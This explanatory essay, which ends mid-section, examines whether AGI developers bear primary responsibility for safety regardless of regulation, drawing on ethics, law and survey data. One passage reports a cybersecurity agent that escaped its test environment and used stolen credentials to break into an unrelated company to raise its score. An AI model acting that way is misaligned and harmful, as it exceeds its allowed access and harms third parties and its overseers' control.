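# The responsibility of AGI developers for the safety of their systems, with or without regulation

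## What the claim says

The companies that build the most capable AI systems say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Such systems could do serious harm, and many people hold that their developers carry the main responsibility for making them safe, whether or not the law requires it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate how responsible various parties are for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high, so the experts did not single out developers.

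The claim is that AGI developers have the primary responsibility for building safeguards into their systems, regardless of regulation. It does not imply that developers who take this responsibility seriously need no regulation, though people tend to draw that conclusion.

### Developers, deployers and users

A developer trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using huge amounts of data until the model does well at a goal the developer has chosen. A deployer builds the finished model into a product or service, or runs it for its own purposes. For example, a bank might put a chatbot on its website, or a city might use a model to sort benefit claims. A user asks the model questions or gives it instructions. The model can also affect people who do none of these things, such as a job applicant whom a screening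 program rejects.

One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. The roles therefore depend on which decisions a company makes. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides these decisions roughly as follows. The developer picks the objective, the training data and the corrections that shape the model's behavior. The deployer writes the standing instructions, chooses the audience and sets limits for the particular use. The user supplies the prompt. Hilbert argues that each step is a deliberate human choice, so even an output nobody foresaw has identifiable people behind it.

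The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name, free or for money. A firm that commissions a system and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if it trained nothing. European rules for providers do not automatically apply to developers in the narrower sense.

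### What "AGI developer" covers

The term "AGI developer" is hard to define because people disagree about what AGI is. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND prefer to define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. These definitions differ because many cognitive tasks are unpaid and much paid work is physical. The disagreement is also old. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

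*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and that scores on existing tests can vary widely. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a model in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago.

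*Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies developing it. If the duty fell only on those who had built AGI, a company could postpone its duty by adopting a definition that is harder to meet.

One way to define an AGI developer is by what the company is trying to build. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) uses "AGI labs" to mean organizations that try to build AGI, and AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* counts Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. But a company could escape this definition by dropping the word from its mission statement, without changing its work. Lawmakers have mostly defined developers by their models instead, and refer to frontier models, the most capable of their time. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to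 train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds further obligations for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The computing threshold is also imperfect, because the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Since the concern is about powerful systems, "AGI developer" is best read as a company that trains frontier models, whatever it calls them.

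### Safety and reliability

A system is safe if it does not cause serious harm, and reliable if it does its intended task consistently. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. It was unreliable as a shopkeeper, but it would be hard to call it unsafe.

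According to the same article, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if success half the time is good enough. If it has to succeed eight times in ten, that drops to 70 minutes.

For the opposite case, Hilbert describes a cybersecurity agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps. Its operator had told it to score well on a security test and had switched off the safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous behavior, to measure the model's raw ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into an unrelated company's systems. It continued for four and a half days and some 17,600 actions, all to raise its score. The agent pursued its assigned score very persistently and was plainly unsafe.

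Arguably, it was not reliable either, because nobody intended the task to include a break-in. If so, some safety failures are also reliability failures, because "the intended task" includes unwritten limits that everyone assumed. A model that writes working malicious code every time anyone asks is a clearer example of reliability without safety. Reliability failures can also be safety failures. A health chatbot that is wrong one time in fifty is unreliable, and it is unsafe for the patient who follows the wrong answer.

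The difference affects how much a developer owes, and to whom. A dissatisfied customer can drop an unreliable product, but the company that the agent broke into was never a customer and had no such option.

### Three places for safeguards

Internal safeguards are protections that the developer builds itself, some of them through the model's training. In a common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters consistently mark down instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse requests for them.

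Other safeguards run outside the model. A separate program can read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones, which helps when the model fails to refuse as it was trained to. This works only while the developer controls the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can run it without the filter.

That leaves the company's own decisions, such as holding back a release until testers have finished their work. These decisions begin well before launch. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites an argument by the evaluation group METR that testing shortly before public release is inadequate, because risk already arises while a company is developing a model and using it internally. Deciding whether to give a test agent internet access is therefore also a safety decision.

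Hilbert's cybersecurity agent shows how these protections depend on each other. The safety classifiers existed, and somebody decided to run the test without them.

### Before the harm and after it

"Responsibility" can mean a duty to prevent harm or having to answer for harm that has already happened. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers in the first sense, before anything has gone wrong. After a drowning, an inquest is held to determine who was responsible in the second sense.

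Forward-looking responsibility often comes with a position. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) calls this role responsibility, the kind a person has as a parent, an employee or a friend. Saeri and colleagues meant this kind when they defined obligation, one part of their measure, as the extent to which a party "should proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk". Hilbert sets out three questions that courts ask about backward-looking responsibility. Can we attribute the conduct to this party? Did it cause the harm, and was harm of that sort foreseeable? What share should the party bear?

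A company that skips every test and gets lucky has neglected its duty, even though it has no harm to answer for. A company may also have to pay for an injury its system causes despite every sensible precaution, because strict liability applies regardless of how careful it was. But what a company did before an injury often decides how it is judged afterward. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a developer's safeguards, and how robust they were, as evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

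The other distinction is between a moral duty and two kinds of legal duty, regulation and liability. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model will guide a stranger through breaking into a hospital's network, and the company releases it anyway. If the company has a moral duty to prevent such harm, it breaches that duty by releasing the model, even if no one ever tries the attack. Under regulation, a public authority sets rules in advance, such as a required test or report, and can fine the company for breaking them, whether or not an attack occurs. Liability arises only after damage is done. If attackers use the model to shut the hospital down, the hospital can sue, and a court decides whether the developer has to pay.

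Regulation and liability can each exist without the other. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalizes those that fail to, but it has created no new liability for harm that AI causes, as *The Conscience Fallacy* notes. *Translation and data ethics* observes that recent legislation tends to place obligations on developers without necessarily settling who is liable. Hilbert describes American courts using product liability and the law of agency, both much older than AI, to hold AI companies to account without a unifying federal statute. "Regardless of regulation" therefore need not mean "in the absence of law", since a person who wants no AI regulator may still be content for injured people to sue.

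### Four claims

The one-sentence idea contains three claims, and the conclusion that people draw from it is a fourth.

1. Developers have a moral duty to build safeguards into their systems (the duty claim).
2. That duty is primary, so that developers hold the first or largest share of it (the primacy claim).
3. The duty holds whatever the law says (the independence claim).
4. Developers who accept the duty can be left to police themselves (the self-policing claim).

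Someone can accept the duty claim but reject any of the claims that follow it. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues thought governance actors had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies", which is hard to reconcile with the primacy claim. Someone else might accept the primacy claim but deny the independence claim, on the view that legislators decide what a company owes the public and a company that obeys them has met its obligations. People's judgments of these claims will depend partly on what they think grounds the duty, such as the developer's control over the system or its knowledge of the dangers.

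The survey supports the primacy claim less firmly than its ratings suggest. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so an expert could give developers a 5 because they ought to act first, or mainly because they are the ones who can. Experts also did not have to choose between parties, and governments shared the top rating.

Unlike the duty, primacy and independence claims, which concern what developers owe, the self-policing claim is a prediction about what they will do, with a policy attached. President Trump endorsed something like it in September 2026, when six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. He called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Towards best practices in AGI safety* sketches a sequence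 in which companies try out ways of governing themselves, the best become standards, and the standards eventually become law. Someone who favors self-policing on those terms holds a milder position than the self-policing claim, because they want regulation later.

A restaurant cook ought not to serve spoiled fish. That duty falls on the cook before it falls on the diner or the health inspector, and it would hold even in a town with no food laws. A person can believe this and still want inspectors, because cooks are sometimes careless or short of money, and diners cannot see into the kitchen.

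Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They report that experts hold developers primarily responsible, and conclude that voluntary action alone is insufficient because a developer that slows down for safety bears the losses itself while society at large benefits. This conclusion is the researchers' own inference. The experts rated risks and responsibilities, but their ratings did not cover whether companies could regulate themselves or whether the duty would still hold without law.

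Developers' duty to make their systems safe supports letting them police themselves only if we also assume that developers who accept the duty will carry it out even when doing so is expensive, and that outsiders would find out if they did not.

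## Why developers might owe a duty that no law imposes

Most people would think that a developer whose model could help someone break into a hospital's network ought to do something about it before release, even in a country with no AI law. They may disagree about why, and the reason matters because it determines whom the developer owes, how much, and when it has done enough. There are five main possible reasons: the developer creates a risk for people who never agreed to it, has the most control over the system, knows the most about it, makes money from it, and has invited people's trust.

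### Creating a risk without consent

The argument from risk has three premises:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of serious harm without their consent, unless there is a good enough justification.
2. Releasing a frontier model exposes people to such a risk.
3. Most of them have not consented.

If all three are true, a developer must justify the risk, reduce it until it can, or hold the model back.

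Many philosophers accept something like the first premise. They think people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed, as Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024). The premise needs its "unless" because a strict right would be unworkable. Driving through a town slightly raises everyone's chance of dying, and banning every such act would make society impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. Picking a probability below which risks stop counting also looks arbitrary. Robert Nozick pointed out that we set no such minimum for harms, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. The entry suggests that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. One neighbor may drive past another's house because the other may do the same, and both are better off.

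Developers cannot use that defense as it stands, because the people they put at risk include hospital patients, who do not run rival labs. They can use a looser version, in which patients bear some risk from AI in return for benefits such as better drugs. This is probably their best reply, and it may sometimes succeed. But it does not cover a risk the developer could easily have removed, because patients would have got the same drugs without that risk.

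A developer might object to the second premise on the grounds that nobody knows how large the risk is. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that developers should have to show, before release, that it is small. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. He also warns against judging releases one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development, but if every new model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Häggström puts the current danger in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute, but the premise requires only a real chance of serious harm such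 as hospital break-ins, not extinction.

Häggström illustrates the problem of consent with a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the people a dangerous model would endanger. Häggström accepts that Altman could not ask them all and that no large project would go ahead if everyone had a veto. He calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. A company cannot hold such an election, so until one takes place, it can only reduce the risk or wait.

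If developers owed a duty only because they put people at risk without consent, they would owe safeguards to everyone at risk, including people who never use AI. They would owe those safeguards from the first dangerous test, well before the first sale. But lack of consent can't explain what developers owe to people who have agreed to the risk. Suppose a man signs up for a companion chatbot after reading an accurate warning that it flatters users and can feed delusions. If the developer then watches him lose touch with reality and does nothing, it has wronged him, even though he accepted the risk.

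### Control and knowledge

The argument from control is that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm ought to prevent it. A developer is well placed because it chooses the training data, can add filters, and can switch the model off while it runs the model itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the difficulty that no developer, deployer or user completely controls what an agent does. But the argument does not require complete control. Hilbert compares developers to a parent who lends a 15-year-old the car for a driving lesson. The parent cannot fully control the car from the passenger seat, but chose to lend it.

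If control were the only basis for the duty, a developer would owe whatever its control allowed, and less as its control shrank. This gives the wrong result for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the parameters once others have downloaded them. The developer did control the decision to publish, so it could still be blamed for a reckless release. But suppose the release was reasonable, and a year later the developer discovers that the model gives dangerous medical advice. Because it no longer controls the copies, it would have no duty even to warn the people using them.

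A developer's knowledge of its systems would explain why it owes users a duty. The developer ran the tests, while users cannot inspect the training data or repeat the evaluations. Someone who knows of a hidden danger ought at least to tell the people it threatens. A developer might object that it does not understand its models very well either. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, answers that developers have a duty to find out. He argues that a company is at fault if it could detect a pattern of harm among its users but does not look, whether or not it could have prevented the harm.

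Knowing about a danger seems to give developers a duty to act on it, but it cannot explain why they must look for dangers. If developers had duties only about dangers they already knew of, they could avoid new duties by running no tests. Their duty to investigate must come from something else, such as having created the danger. Knowledge alone also doesn't explain why developers must fix the flaws they find. An outside researcher who discovers a flaw may understand it better than the developer does and probably ought to report it, but nobody expects the researcher to fix it.

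### Profit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI could bring in "literally trillions of dollars per year" in an essay quoted in the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk*. It seems fair that those who collect the money should also bear the costs. Developers also benefit by learning about faults as the public uses their models. Hilbert quotes a description of this process: "the entire planet is red-teaming it for you for free". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Hilbert objects that it is not free, because someone suffers the harm.

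However, profit by itself creates very little duty. A landlord who rents offices to an AI lab also profits from AI but has no duty to provide safeguards. One could reply that the landlord does not endanger anyone, but then the duty comes from creating the risk rather than from profiting.

If profit were the only ground for the duty, developers would owe compensation more than prevention, and a rich company could skip the safeguards and pay the victims. A developer that gives a dangerous model away or runs at a loss would owe nothing. Profit does help to decide who should pay. It also gives reason to doubt how developers will behave, since Amodei's own point was that so much money makes AI very hard to restrain.

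### Invited trust

Lange makes the most developed case for a duty based on trust. A fiduciary is someone who exercises judgment over another person's important interests when that person cannot easily protect them, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. Lange argues that many developers are in this position with their users. They control an assistant's memory, its personality and when it intervenes. Users cannot check whether these choices serve them, and over weeks or months they come to rely on the assistant.

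A developer's power over its users' welfare is not quite enough to make it their fiduciary, because employers have great power over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. The argument also requires that the developer has undertaken to act for the user. The developer does this by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for the user's interests, and so encourages people to depend on it.

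A developer can object that its terms of service promise no such thing. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists disclaimers and terms of service among the means companies use to shift blame to users, to other companies or to the AI itself. Lange replies that fiduciary law typically recognizes an undertaking that someone makes through conduct, even when the contract disavows it. He thinks this argument covers a general-purpose assistant that people use for months and trust with personal details. The argument is weaker for a tool that people use only once, and he does not claim that it applies there.

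Four duties follow.

- **Loyalty.** The developer must not let its interest in keeping people chatting shape the assistant at their expense. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture that she profits from breaches this duty even if the venture succeeds, and Lange thinks a developer can likewise breach it without harming anyone. It must eliminate the conflict of interest or keep it from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.
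- **Care.** The developer must make competent decisions and find out what it needs to know to make them. For example, it should look across many conversations for delusions that build up too slowly for any one user to notice.
- **Good faith.** The developer must use its authority for purposes that users could reasonably expect. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant argue back more often, because it believes this is good for people. It announces the change and loses money by it. He still thinks the company has overstepped, because users did not sign up for its view of how they should live.
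- **Candour.** The developer must tell users about important facts and changes. After the makers of the companion app Replika altered its behavior without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose about fivefold.

Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries argued that fiduciary duties conflicted too deeply with the platforms' business model, and that the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting his claim to long-term use of assistants, and he presents it as a complement to regulation.

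In Lange's account, developers owe these duties to particular users, so the duties do not directly cover bystanders. The hospital that an attacker shuts down never relied on the chatbot. Lange does treat bystanders' interests as a limit on what users can expect. A developer may, for instance, change an assistant to protect third parties without wronging the people who liked it as it was. But this permits developers to protect bystanders without obliging them to. Loyalty to users may even conflict with protecting bystanders, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client is often bad for the opposing party.

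Trust adds to what developers owe their users, but the case for protecting everyone else rests mainly on the risk that developers create. A company that publicly says it is building AGI for everyone's benefit has arguably invited everyone's trust, and perhaps some legislators held off from regulating because they believed it. Most bystanders, though, have not changed what they do because of anything the company said. Developers' control and knowledge affect how much they can reasonably be expected to do about that risk.

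### The UN Guiding Principles

The clearest official statement of a duty independent of law is Principle 11 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. It states that businesses "should avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and should address the harms to human rights in which they are involved. The commentary adds that this responsibility "exists over and above compliance with national laws and regulations". It applies whether or not states are able or willing to meet their own obligations. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework explains in *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* that companies should follow international human rights standards where national law falls below them.

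This applies the independence claim to every business. The document creates no new obligations under international law, and it offers little argument for the claim. The commentary calls the responsibility a "global standard of expected conduct", which is evidence that governments expect it of companies, but someone who doubts that companies have such duties would still want to know why they do.

The Principles apply to AI developers without adjustment, because they cover businesses of every size and sector, and much of their content suits AI well. Under the Principles, companies should look for possible harms as early as they can, and again before a product launch. They should judge how severe a harm is partly by whether it could be remedied, which would place the worst AI risks among the most severe. A developer's responsibility also extends to harms linked to its products through business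 relationships, so it must take into account what its deployers do.

Other parts of the Principles are harder to apply to AI developers. Human rights belong to people, so the Principles fit a rejected job applicant better than a company whose servers an agent has broken into. When a business partner causes harm, the United Nations expects a company to use its leverage and, if that fails, to consider ending the relationship. A developer can cut off a deployer that reaches its model over the internet, but it has no relationship to end with a stranger who downloaded an open-weight model.

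The Principles offer little support to people who want developers to regulate themselves. The first principle is that states must protect people from abuses by businesses, and the commentary recommends a mix of mandatory and voluntary measures.

### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that managers work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which usually means making as much profit as possible within the basic rules of society. A manager who sacrifices profit for a social goal, he argued, is spending other people's money. In effect, the manager taxes shareholders, customers or workers and decides how to use the proceeds, which in a democracy is the government's job. One of Friedman's examples, a company that reduces pollution by more than the law or its own interests require, is uncomfortably close to AI safety.

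Friedman objects only to safeguards that are neither profitable nor required by law, which are the ones at issue here. But his rules are stricter than his reputation suggests. He expects companies to follow "ethical custom" as well as law, and he rules out deception and fraud, so a developer could not hide a known danger from its customers. He also accepts that owners may set up a corporation for purposes other than profit, such as a hospital or a school. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and its investors knew this when they bought shares.

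The more basic reply is that owners cannot give managers a permission they do not have themselves. If it would be wrong for a shareholder to endanger strangers herself, it is still wrong when she pays a manager to do it, and she has no right to demand the money the company saves that way. If the people downstream already have a claim not to be poisoned, pollution control is more like paying a debt than making a gift to society at the owners' expense, which is how Friedman treats it.

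So the central disagreement is whether strangers have such claims before any law grants them. The argument from risk implies that they do, but only against risks that nobody can justify to them.

Friedman also doubted that managers knew enough to pursue social goals, because running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation. His objection is sound for inflation but weaker for AI safety, because a developer is an expert on its own model and often knows more about it than any legislator.

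Friedman's worry about democracy is harder to answer. A manager who decides how much risk the public should bear is making a political decision that nobody elected him to make. But this is as true when he takes the risk as when he spends money to reduce it. Friedman and Häggström, who agree on little else, both give reasons to want the public to set the limit on risk. Friedman also warns that customers will leave for less scrupulous rivals, which raises the separate question of whether the duty still holds under competition.

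### Can a company have duties?

Friedman wrote that "only people can have responsibilities." If he was right, "OpenAI has a duty" is at best shorthand for the duties of some people who work there.

The philosopher Peter French disagreed in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that companies can act intentionally and can therefore be morally responsible. A company has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organization chart and rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's own. When a board votes under those rules to release a model, it acts on the company's reasons, which may differ from any director's private reasons.

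In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit proposed that to be responsible, an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. He argued that organized groups can meet these conditions, and that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments.

For example, suppose a committee of three will release a model only if the testing was thorough and the safeguards work. The first member thinks the testing was thorough but the safeguards are weak. The second thinks the safeguards work but the testing was poor. The third thinks the model meets both conditions. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the committee releases the model, although two of its three members think it should not. They all voted honestly, so it is hard to blame any of them for the result, but on Pettit's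 view we can still blame the company.

Manuel Velasquez rejected this in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). He argued that an agent is responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries it out with its own body, and a company has no mind or body of its own. He also feared that holding companies responsible would let guilty individuals escape blame and make innocent members suffer. In the committee's case, a sceptic like Velasquez could ask who chose such a strange voting rule, and whether anyone noticed the problem and kept quiet.

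The duty to build safeguards holds whether it falls on the company, as French and Pettit's view allows, or only on the directors, managers and engineers who make the decisions, as Velasquez's view implies. If those people leave, French and Pettit can say that the company still ought to repair a model it released three years ago. Velasquez would have to say that the new staff ought to repair it, presumably because the duty comes with the job.

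### The responsibility gap

The last objection concerns learning machines. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and so is responsible for the program's errors, but a learning machine changes its behavior with experience. One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could have predicted this. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

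But the manufacturer knew the elevator would sometimes make mistakes, because the elevator learns by trial and error. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is Hilbert's main point.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a fair die does not choose any particular roll. But if five sixes in a row would injure somebody, the maker can work out that this will happen about once in every 7,800 sets of five rolls, and can decide whether to sell the die anyway. So when a system is unpredictable by design, the developer is at fault for the decision to design and release it rather than for the particular output. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might shift some of the responsibility to the user,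 though a warning is less help to bystanders, who never see it.

Knowingly releasing an unpredictable system is not always wrong, though. The elevator may be worth having if the worst it does is make people late. Releasing a system would be reckless if its occasional mistake were a break-in at a hospital and the developer could not stop it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) offers a rough test for autonomous hacking tools, which is that developers should withhold a tool if it makes attacks easier by significantly more than it helps defense.

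When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", a sentence that Häggström finds alarming. No catastrophe followed, but this does not show that releasing the model was the right decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Sending the load across without reinforcing the bridge is a bad decision even if the bridge holds. Whether OpenAI's decision was bad depends on how large the risk looked at the time and what the company could have done about it. Because OpenAI had written about the risk, it could not have claimed afterward that the possibility had never occurred to it.

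*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers another way to close the gap: letting the law sanction the AI itself. An engineering manager quoted in *No One to Blame* saw the difficulty: "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." A fine might work if the AI held its own money, but its developer would still have decided to release it.

Part of the gap remains, because a developer might test a model carefully, publish what it finds and release the model for good reasons, and the model might still cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. It would be unfair to blame the developer for that, as Matthias says, although a court might still have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. But his argument is about blame after something has gone wrong, and the duty to build safeguards comes earlier. A developer that cannot predict what its model will do has more reason to limit what the model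 can reach, watch what it does, and keep a way to shut it down.

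## How responsibility is shared among developers, deployers, users and governments

Developers, deployers, users and governments can all help keep AI from doing harm. A bank decides whether to let a model judge loan applications, a loan officer decides whether to check the model's answers, and a government decides whether to set rules for any of them. The primacy claim is that the developer's duty comes first, but this is hard to assess without knowing what "first" means.

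### Four meanings of "primary"

A party can have primary responsibility in at least four senses:

1. It must act before anyone else does.
2. It bears the largest share of the work or the blame.
3. It cannot delegate the duty. It may pay someone else to do the work, but it still answers if the work goes undone.
4. It answers by default, unless someone else turns out to be at fault.

Acting first, doing the work, owing a duty, bearing the blame and paying the penalty often fall to different people. An architect acts first because nobody can build without drawings, but a builder who leaves out the steel bears most of the blame. A landlord may hire a firm to do nearly all the work of maintaining the fire escape, but the landlord still owes the tenants a way out. When a camera photographs a speeding car, many places fine the owner unless she can show that someone else was driving, so she may be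 fined for what another driver did.

Developers act before deployers and users, but this is weak evidence that they bear more responsibility. The companies that supply computing power act earlier still, and the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave them comparatively little responsibility. The experts gave users a moderate rating at most. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". That is a good reason for developers to act, but it does not settle how much blame they deserve when a user misbehaves.

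A law can also assign responsibility without naming a primary party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports that, in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law holds developers and deployers responsible according to how much each was at fault. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a more modest demand, that "at least one human entity" be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. This would ensure that someone is accountable by default, without specifying who.

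### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

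Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and returned to it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues. She found the problem at four levels. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, different teams write different parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to accident reports, any one of which might have been harmless without the others.

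Machine learning adds more contributors, because a company may adapt a model that another company trained on data that a third collected. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that training also blends their contributions. When a model refuses a request, the refusal draws on its training data, people's rankings of its answers and its written principles all at once, so nobody can trace it to a single contributor. This makes it hard to blame a particular engineer or rater. It matters less for dividing responsibility between companies, since the developer chose to combine those contributions and release the result.

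The same work describes the opposite danger, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. A loan officer who has forty seconds to approve each of a model's decisions is in this position.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think writers on the problem of many hands are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson later moved toward prevention. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he accepts that even after we blame everyone as much as they deserve, the total blame may be too small for the disaster. He therefore proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch over an organization's structure and correct its defects, though he admits the irony of addressing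 the problem of many hands by adding more. If those people neglect the job, we know whom to blame, however many others contributed to the failure.

### Everyone, unless they can show otherwise

In *Faultless responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) takes a stricter view of harms that arise from a combination of actions that are harmless on their own. He proposes that everyone who causally contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. If three companies contributed, each would bear all of the responsibility rather than a third. A company that can show it was not involved would bear none, and the degree of responsibility can vary for the rest.

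Two Dutch cases show how responsibility could depend on how easily each party can put things right. Dutch law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, each of the three is fully responsible, because any of them can easily put things right. The law also allowed three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. When a fourth tied up in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

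Floridi aims more to prevent harm than to punish it. Cyclists who know the rule will avoid joining a pair and will also avoid letting a third cyclist join them. He accepts that the rule can seem unfair to people who meant no harm, but replies that they at least had notice of it. He also concedes that cautious people may do more than their share while reckless ones rely on them. For example, a careful AI deployer might withdraw a useful product because it does not trust the developer, while careless deployers kept offering theirs.

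On this view, developers, deployers and users start out equally responsible. A developer bears primary responsibility only when deployers and users could not easily have fixed the problem.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi also focused on ease of prevention, arguing that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff relied on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972).

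Suppose a flaw in a model will cause $5 million of harm. The developer can fix it for $100,000, or each of the 1,000 banks that use the model can add its own check for $2,000, which comes to $2 million. Either would be worth the money, but the developer's fix costs a twentieth as much, so the developer should make it. If the flaw appears only when the model reads one bank's unusual application form, and the bank can redesign the form for $500, the bank should act instead. The cost of a precaution includes the cost of discovering that it is needed, so responsibility should depend on what each party knows as well as what it controls.

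This principle supports giving developers primary responsibility for flaws that affect every use of a model. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that one safeguard in a model can reduce many risks at once.

The principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply has two limits. First, that party may have done nothing wrong. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* discusses a factory that pollutes a household's air, where the cheapest solution may be for the household to move. Similarly, a hospital might be able to patch its network more cheaply than a developer could stop its model from helping attackers. The hospital may then have a reason to patch, but it would hardly be to blame for the attack. Second, the principle works best when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. A developer's filter and a bank's human reviewer catch different mistakes,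 so it may be worth having both.

### Grading responsibility by layer

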